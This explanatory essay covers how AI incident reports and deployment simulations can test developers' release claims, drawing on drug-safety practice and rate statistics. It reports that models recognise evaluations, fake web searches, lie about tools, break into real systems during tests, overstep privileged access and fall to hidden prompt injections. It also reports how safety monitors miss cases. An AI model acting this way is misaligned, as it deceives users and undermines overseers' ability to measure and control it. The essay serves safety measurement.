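# Using incident reports from deployed AI to revise claims about model safety

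## Release claims, incident reports and the lesson of drug safety

An AI incident report alleges that an AI system misbehaved or caused harm in use. Journalists, users, companies and regulators all write these reports, and anyone who gathers enough of them can compare them with what the developer claimed about the model at release. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. A company makes claims about a new drug based on trials, doctors and patients report what happens to people who take it, and the regulator uses these reports to revise the official account of the drug's risks.

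A *release claim* is a developer's statement at release about how a model will behave in use. An *event* is one actual occurrence of the misbehaviour or harm in question, whether or not anyone reports it. An *incident report* is an allegation that an event occurred, and it may be wrong. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused harm but did not.

### What a developer claims

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long document on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card rests on a *safety framework*, the company's standing policy on which capabilities are dangerous enough to need extra protection. Some developers also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, split into claims and backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its argument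 about misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low".

Later data can test some of these claims far more easily than others. The easiest to test are those that give a rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored while its own staff used the model. Other claims compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

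Claims about thresholds place a model above or below a set level. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts whom a novel biological or chemical weapons programme would need. Claims about safeguards hold only while the safeguards work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to everyone.

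A count of incidents can't directly contradict an overall grade of risk, but incidents can still lead a developer to change the grade. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its grade to "low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic therefore revised a claim because of incidents, but without a stated rule for how far a given amount of bad news should move the grade. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that such ratings remain "a function of vibes", but tentatively agreed that the risk was still low in November.

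### The tests behind the claims

OpenAI's card for Astra describes typical tests. One set uses real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Another uses *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A *honeypot* test plants an illicit shortcut and records whether the model takes it. OpenAI put one inside extremely hard hacking exercises, run without the usual cyber safeguards. Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI also simulated deployment by having the new model continue conversations or tasks taken from real past use. Anthropic's evidence includes tests by expert red teams, who try to extract dangerous help from the model, and work by outside evaluators such as METR, which had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1.

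OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations do not represent error rates in average traffic, and that zero attacks on the honeypot does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. Most headline numbers in a system card are therefore useful for ranking models under stress, but are poor forecasts of what an ordinary user will encounter.

### Why tests before release miss things

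*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, names three weaknesses in the usual tests: they cover too few situations, their prompts do not resemble real use, and models can tell when they are being tested.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures if its sample is too small. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a week would produce about ten such failures in that time.

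Testers also write prompts for the failures they have thought of. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models picked up a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search, which the company named "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later concluded that auditing simulated ordinary traffic would have caught this before release.

The recognition problem is harder to measure. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, apparently relying on cues such as exam-style questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models a similar question, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like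 than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1 percent, and another study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Better test design may help. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as on deployment prompts, with jailbreak tests the exception.

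Tests can also make a model look worse than it would in deployment. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse when it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Something close to this happened in the incidents whose disclosure changed Anthropic's risk grade. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

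### The precedent of drug safety

Drug regulators face the sample-size problem with every approval. Suppose a drug badly injures one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case, and a single case would be hard to attribute to the drug. So regulators approve drugs on the trial evidence and continue to monitor them. Much of this monitoring relies on *spontaneous reporting*, the collection of reports that people choose to send in, rather than a systematic search for events. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the main purpose of screening such reports as early detection of reactions that are rare, unexpected, slow to appear or long-lasting, which nobody can fully identify before a drug goes on sale.

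The diabetes drug troglitazone illustrates this process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in January 1997, after trials in which about 2,500 patients took it. Some of those patients had raised liver enzymes, but none had liver failure. Within the year, there were reports of liver failure, including fatal cases. The British supplier withdrew the drug in December 1997, two months after launching it. The FDA had the manufacturer strengthen the label's warnings several times and did not ask for withdrawal until March 2000. Much the same reports led to withdrawal decisions more than two years apart, so incident data alone may not settle a safety question.

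Drug safety is a good parallel for AI in the most important respects. In both, the harms of interest are rare, the exposed population is enormous, and much of the evidence depends on people choosing to report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for adverse event reporting on AI and cites the American systems for drugs and vaccines as examples. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) names drug safety and aviation among the precedents, but finds that AI lacks both the infrastructure for consistent reporting and an agreed way to analyse the reports.

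### Where the analogy strains

A tablet sold under one name has the same contents in its fifth year as in its first, but an AI model may change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model, complicate that comparison. Incident reports that give only a product name may therefore group different products together.

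A second difficulty is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. A prompt that causes a failure for one user will tend to cause it for others, so incidents cluster. By contrast, cases of a rare drug reaction are more or less independent, because side effects depend heavily on the patient. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether harm from one model to many people counts as one incident or many. Either way, fifty reports of one flaw provide less evidence about a model's general behavior than fifty unrelated reports. Copying also lets a developer fix a flaw for every user at once, which no drug company can do.

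People deliberately and repeatedly attack AI models, whereas hardly anyone takes a medicine to bring on its side effects. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. This kind of failure rate depends on how hard attackers try, so it can rise even if the model doesn't change.

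The last difference favours AI, because a developer can search its own logs instead of waiting for a complaint. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

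A word-for-word log of use is more complete than anything drug regulators have, including medical records. But the missed set shows that a log search can still fail to find some cases, and logs don't record harm that happens after a conversation ends. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Three quantities in every count

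A count of reports mixes together three things. One is the rate of events per unit of use, which is what a release claim is usually about. Another is *exposure*, the amount of use in which the event could have occurred, for example conversations or agent tasks. The last is the *reporting probability*, the chance that an event becomes a report in the database under analysis. They combine by multiplication:

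expected reports = rate × exposure × reporting probability

Take an invented model whose developer claims at most 1 event per 100,000 conversations. In a month with 50 million conversations, a model exactly at that ceiling produces 500 events, and if 2% of them reach the database, the analyst should expect 10 reports. Suppose that the expected number later doubles to 20. Quite different histories give the same figure:

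| What changed | Events per 100,000 conversations | Conversations | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 1 | 50 million | 2% | 10 |
| The model got worse | 2 | 50 million | 2% | 20 |
| Use doubled | 1 | 100 million | 2% | 20 |
| Publicity led more people to report | 1 | 50 million | 4% | 20 |
| The model got safer while use quadrupled | 0.5 | 200 million | 2% | 20 |

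Only the second row breaks the claim, and in the last row reports double while the model improves.

The identity assumes that each report describes a real event and that no event is counted twice. Real databases need cleaning before that is true, starting with a *case definition*, the written rule for which reports count. The identity also gives an expected number of reports, and actual counts vary around it. If 10 reports are expected, any count from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable, and the range is wider when reports clump together.

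To calculate the event rate, an analyst divides the number of reports by exposure and by the reporting probability, but usually lacks at least one of the two. Developers know their exposure but seldom publish it in a usable form. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists better exposure reporting as one requirement for accurate monitoring. Often nobody knows the reporting probability. In the starting month above, if the analyst knows only that it is between 1% and 10%, then 10 reports imply anything from 0.2 to 2 events per 100,000 conversations. The claimed ceiling of 1 is within that range, so the count cannot show whether the true rate is below it. This is why Cutroneo and colleagues firmly object to studies that calculate how common a side effect is from spontaneous reports alone.

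Incident reports can set a minimum for the observed rate even when the reporting probability is unknown. Because that probability can't exceed 1, the rate must be at least the number of verified, distinct reports divided by exposure. If the hypothetical developer's 50 million conversations yielded 800 such reports, the model would have exceeded its ceiling of 500 events, however many more went unreported. But a month with only three reports wouldn't show that the model had stayed under its ceiling, since a low reporting probability could explain the small number.

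## Stating a release claim that later data can contradict

The invented developer's 800 reports could contradict its claim only because the claim set a ceiling of 500 events. Real developers often don't state a ceiling. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes how the model sometimes overreaches during engineering work, for example by using privileged access without clear approval, and then adds, "Overall the prevalence of this behavior is very low." Someone who later learned of 50 such cases, or 5,000, couldn't tell whether they contradicted that sentence.

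### The parts of a testable claim

A claim like this is testable only if it specifies a behaviour, a population of uses, a unit of exposure, a ceiling, a measuring procedure fixed in advance, and a date for checking. One forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes several of these. It estimated that a *grader*, a language model with written instructions for labelling replies, would mark about 0.056% of conversation turns as potential harassment. The behaviour is whatever that grader marks, the population is ChatGPT traffic like that of the preceding model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the unit is one turn.

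OpenAI's forecast has no upper limit for the rate and no date. If the rate turned out to be 0.07%, it would be reasonable for a critic to call the forecast wrong and for OpenAI to call it close. The forecast is also for the model without the filters that OpenAI runs around it, and OpenAI expected the rate in actual use to be lower. Users see only what gets past the filters, so their reports are evidence about the rate in actual use rather than the one OpenAI forecast.

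Changing any one part of the claim can greatly change the number. On OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 failed the harassment test 17.8% of the time, roughly 300 times the forecast for ordinary traffic. The number also depends on the unit. If conversations average ten turns, a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 turns occurs in about 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A developer who counts turns and a journalist who counts conversations could therefore report rates that differ tenfold for the same events.

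The measuring procedure has to stay fixed because graders make mistakes, and different graders make different ones. GPT-5.5 scored noticeably worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but OpenAI found that the grader had been penalising translations of hateful text, which its policy allows. OpenAI also tested a monitor that rates the severity of its coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of runs on 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, and in 69% of runs on 63 borderline transcripts. A developer who rewrote the monitor's instructions between making a forecast and checking it could therefore change the measured rate even if the model stayed the same. Keeping the grader fixed doesn't remove its errors, but it means the same errors affect both measurements.

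The date matters because rates change while a model is in use. Without an agreed measurement period, a developer can dismiss bad early figures as temporary problems, and a critic can wait for a bad month to cite.

### How low a ceiling can a clean test support?

Developers often have no failures at all to report from a test, and it is tempting to read that as a rate of zero. Suppose that the true rate is *p* per conversation and that a tester examines *n* independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures is

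(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were large, a clean result would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number could also be far lower, or zero.

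The rule also gives how large a test a claim needs. To support a ceiling of 1 in a million, a developer needs about 3 million conversations without a failure. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the test finds one failure, 6.3 if it finds two and 7.8 if it finds three.

Astra provides a real example of a zero count. In the simulation of internal coding work, the monitor reviewed 54,218 tasks and gave none of them a 4, the rating for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 5.5 per 100,000 tasks, or about one in 18,000. An agent that handles millions of tasks could still produce many such cases at that rate.

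Even this bound assumes that the monitor catches every event. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(s × n). OpenAI tested how well the GPT-5.5 monitor handled unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour by deleting the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases as severity 3. If it caught a similarly low share of severity-4 events, the bound would more than double for any kind of plan that its instructions didn't describe.

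The rule also depends on the model behaving in the test as it does in use. OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. Discarding those runs would barely change *n*. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it is a greater worry, because a larger sample would not correct for it.

### A forecast put to the test

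The deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues is the most complete published attempt to make numerical forecasts of a model's misbehaviour and check them against real use. The researchers sampled user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. They kept each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the *prefix*), deleted the rest, and had the new model write the next reply.

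An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then froze a grader for each of 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as lying about tools. The forecast for each category was the share of simulated replies that its grader flagged. After release, the same graders labelled real replies.

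The study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, across four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For the earlier models, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

Three hypotheses were registered publicly. One was that the simulation would beat a "no change" forecast, which carries over the previous model's rates. Another was that it would beat forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of deliberately difficult conversations. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The checking window was also fixed, at 7 to 21 days after release.

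The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was released, and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Registering the new forecasts before seeing the outcomes protects against fitting them to the results, but a strict release claim would have to rest on the March forecasts. Their advantage over challenging prompts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

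#### What it got right

The simulation was good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Among the disallowed-content categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts did so for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the scores gave no direction. Without those three, the simulation still leads by 9 of 10 to 7 of 10, but that is very few cases.

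Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Some of these misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so a method can achieve a high correlation by separating the common from the rare, even if it misses individual rates by a factor of two or three. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

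#### What it got wrong

The simulation did not beat "no change" overall. It had the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A selection of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies, shows how uneven it was:

| Category | Previous model ("no change") | Simulation forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
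| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a rate *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* sampled replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

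A lower penalty is better. Because the penalty depends on actual counts, common misbehaviours dominate the average. The simulation did worse than "no change" by a larger margin on fabricated facts alone than it did overall, so it would have won without that category. Its success on lying about tools helped it almost as much. The overall result therefore depends heavily on two of the 20 categories.

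More generally, "no change" was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than "no change" did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Large changes are the most important to anticipate when deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

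The comparison narrowly favoured the simulation over challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they made the correction even though it improved those forecasts.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, the faked web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If a developer had multiplied the forecast by five as a safety margin and published a ceiling of 8.5, the observed rate would still have been about four times the ceiling. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

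#### Looking for the unexpected

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted. Their threshold of 0.003% comes from a stricter version of the rule of three. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, with a 5% total chance of missing any, or 0.5% each. The chance of seeing a behaviour fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when its expected count is 20, which is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 in a sample of about 700,000. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000. The researchers' threshold is nearly seven times higher because they required ten sightings instead of one and guarded against ten separate misses.

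Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit catches everything that appears ten times. The only behaviour it caught, in hindsight, was calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own deployment. The overall error then splits into two factors:

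forecast / observed = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / observed)

The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it isolates the change in what people asked. The second compares simulated and real replies in the same deployment, so it isolates how realistic the simulation is. An overestimate in one factor can partly cancel an underestimate in the other.

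Poor realism accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate because a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation that may have changed or disappeared.

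This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. However, the models studied resembled one another, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what a model can do.

### What the forecasts leave untested

All the ChatGPT conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies build products on the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The data also lacked employee traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The accuracy figures therefore apply to a filtered subset of consumer chats. They don't cover a customer service bot with its own instructions, or an agent with permission to delete files, where a single failure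 can do much more damage than a bad reply.

The researchers also ran a separate test on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff. A second language model simulated the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Without this access, a judge asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 runs were also close to those in real ones. But this test compares a model with itself on its own past tasks, which is easier than forecasting how its successor will behave.

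People outside the company can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use such forecasts to challenge a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten, but could hardly use them to challenge one that is wrong by a factor of two.

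### Harms that a rate per reply does not capture

A developer can meet every ceiling it sets and still see serious harm, if the harm falls outside the behaviour, population or unit that it chose. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, looked for this kind of gap in 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They took the incidents from three public collections and assigned each one a primary failure, the one most directly tied to the harm:

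| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone can't anticipate the kinds of harm that reports about children most often describe. Three of their cases show different ways a release claim can miss such harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so a claim about harm to its users would leave them out. In another case, a 14-year-old who had spent months in conversation with a companion chatbot died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a conversation can end in harm without any single reply breaking a rule,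 so a claim that limits bad replies could miss it. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector made an ordinary error, and most of the harm came from a procedure with no human check before the police response.

The study is weaker evidence of a gap between benchmarks and reality than its title suggests. Jiao and colleagues inferred the gap from how they sorted the incidents, without comparing any system's benchmark scores with its incident record, and the sorting is debatable. For example, they classed it as a deployment failure when Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but testing the model with a stated age of 13 could have caught the problem. Agreement between the two coders on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.80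 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The collection also covers many systems other than chatbots, such as robotaxis and recommendation algorithms.

Press coverage also favours sudden and shocking events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. The shares in the table therefore describe what gets reported and don't measure how often these events happen per child or per conversation. The cases do establish that these routes to harm exist. A developer that markets a companion app to teenagers could respond by making a claim about whole conversations over several weeks, alongside its claim about single replies.

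### Rewriting a weak claim

The figures OpenAI published beside the sentence about Astra's overreach can make that sentence testable. In the simulation, 34 of the 54,218 tasks (63 per 100,000) received a rating of 3 or higher. A 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

A ceiling of 63 per 100,000 would be too tight, because chance alone could push the count above it. The 95% upper bound for 34 events in that many tasks is about 83 per 100,000. The simulation may also underestimate the real rate, so we can multiply that bound by 1.5, the median error in the ChatGPT study, to get 125. This allowance is modest, since half of the study's forecasts missed by more, but it keeps the ceiling just below the 135 per 100,000 recorded for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same simulation. A looser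 ceiling would reduce the developer's risk of being contradicted but give everyone else less information.

| Part | "Very low" rewritten |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | An action that the monitor rates at severity 3 or higher |
| Population | Codex tasks by OpenAI staff that involve at least one tool call |
| Unit of exposure | One task, judged on its final turn |
| Ceiling | 125 flagged tasks per 100,000 |
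| Measuring procedure | The monitor and instructions used in the simulation, unchanged, on a random sample of 100,000 real tasks |
| Date for checking | Tasks from days 7 to 21 after release, with the count published by day 45 |

The population is narrow because OpenAI simulated only internal work, and OpenAI cautions against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. A claim about customers would need its own sample and ceiling.

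The developer can also say in advance how it will interpret the count. A model exactly at the ceiling would produce 145 or more flags less than 5% of the time, so a count that high would contradict the claim. A count of 106 or fewer would support it, because the 95% upper bound would be below 125. A count from 107 to 144 would be inconclusive until the developer checked more tasks.

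## Collecting reports and turning them into countable cases

OpenAI could check the rewritten claim about Astra by sampling its own records. Outsiders don't have those records, so they depend on reports that other people chose to write. Developers need such reports too, because their logs miss some events. Anyone counting cases from these reports has to decide what qualifies as one case, and those decisions can change the total more than a thousandfold.

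### Where reports come from

| Source | Who reports | What a record contains | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news articles | Description, date, developer, deployer, harmed parties | Model version, severity |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that groups and sorts news articles | Summary, date, country, industry, type of harm | A reliable line between one event and several |
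| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone, with review before publication | Description, country, sector, system name, purpose | Harmed parties, severity |
| Social media searches | Users who post about what happened | Screenshot or shared transcript, with a comment | Private and confidential use |
| User complaints | Customers and other affected people | Whatever the complainant noticed | Technical detail, public access |
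| Developers' logs and classifiers | Automated monitors | Full text, time, model version | Harm outside the conversation, public access |

Editors of the AI Incident Database review every submission and try to give each event one entry, however many articles describe it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 1,460 entries earlier in 2026. The database's *Chatbot developers* page now lists incident 1783, which has six reports.

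How fast the database grows depends heavily on who has time to contribute. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted nearly half of the database's incidents as of May 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, compared with the 108 Atherton had reported for the three months to January. That increase doesn't mean that harm rose by a third, because the newer batch includes a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton found by noticing faked election videos there and working backwards through the local press. Entries also lag behind events. An AI agent's attempt to delete a user's emails on 23 February 2026 did not get an incident number until at least May.

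The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, a monitor that listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and hazards made up more than a third of the list when *A pragmatic classification framework* counted them separately. Some entries describe no event at all, such as one on a general warning about AI from China's minister of state security. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the monitor out of its study of 499 incidents, partly because software curates it.

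AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers controversies as well as incidents, which makes its scope wider. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries there in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657. Some AIAAIC entries concerned disputes over training data, which might not count as incidents elsewhere. The two collections shared only six data fields, so merging them loses much of what each contains.

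Most complaints and logs stay inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed eleven AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that six explicitly described a channel for people to report problems. Developers' own monitors typically work in layers. Fast classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews search stored logs for failures the quicker checks missed.

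Even so, people find many of the problems. In Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common for generative AI, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. These figures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), and Sidhu and colleagues cite the first one.

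The 38.3% covers incidents of all kinds, so it does not measure how much model misbehaviour monitors miss. Most of the incidents were slow service or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output from a model. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview. But Chen and colleagues note that users often had to report the invalid outputs, because many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. A developer that counts only what its classifiers flag will probably undercount the failures that a release claim is about.

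### Writing the case definition

A case definition should restate the behaviour from the release claim in terms that someone reading reports can apply. The rewritten claim about Astra counts actions that a monitor rates at 3 or higher. A newspaper article has no such rating, so an analyst would have to use the description behind it and judge whether a reasonable user would strongly object to the action. If a report includes a full transcript, the developer can run the original monitor on it.

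*A pragmatic classification framework* offers a template called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe) for turning a vague worry into a question with a countable answer. For example, when outside customers give Astra access to their files for coding tasks (subject and opportunity), in how many of those tasks does it delete or expose data without permission (risk event) each month (timeframe)?

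The definition must also specify whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database accepts them, the OECD classifies potential harm as a hazard, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm. An analyst who combines cases from all three without applying their own rule will be counting different kinds of events together.

The analyst should write the definition before reading the reports, to avoid stretching it to fit a striking story. A trial search can still show that the definition is too narrow. For instance, if the question is about teenagers, the search may return few full matches and many partial ones involving adults. The analyst can then widen the question, but has to apply the new version to every report again.

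### One event, one case

News coverage of an event can continue for months, as lawsuits and analysis follow the first reports. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about an old event may become a new entry. To catch such duplicates, an analyst can compare the date of the event, the product, the action and specific details such as the user or company involved. Matching on product and action alone merges separate cases in which different users suffered the same failure.

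Composite stories, which describe a pattern or many events, can distort a count far more than duplicates do. In *A pragmatic classification framework*, a language model searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It found 12 for 2025 and estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

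The researchers then read the 12 entries. Six were about individual people, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. Two of the composite stories accounted for nearly the whole total. One was about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The other was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which is closer to measuring exposure than counting harms.

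A search of the OECD monitor had a similar problem on a smaller scale:

| Database and counting rule | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all harms the model estimated | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the counting rule, the count for 2025 was three times, ten times or at least 5,000 times the count for 2024. Only the hand-cleaned counts refer to distinct events, and they are too small to establish a trend. The search tool is designed to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the researchers used other data for their main estimate. Composite stories are still worth keeping in a separate file, since some contain usage figures that an analyst will need later.

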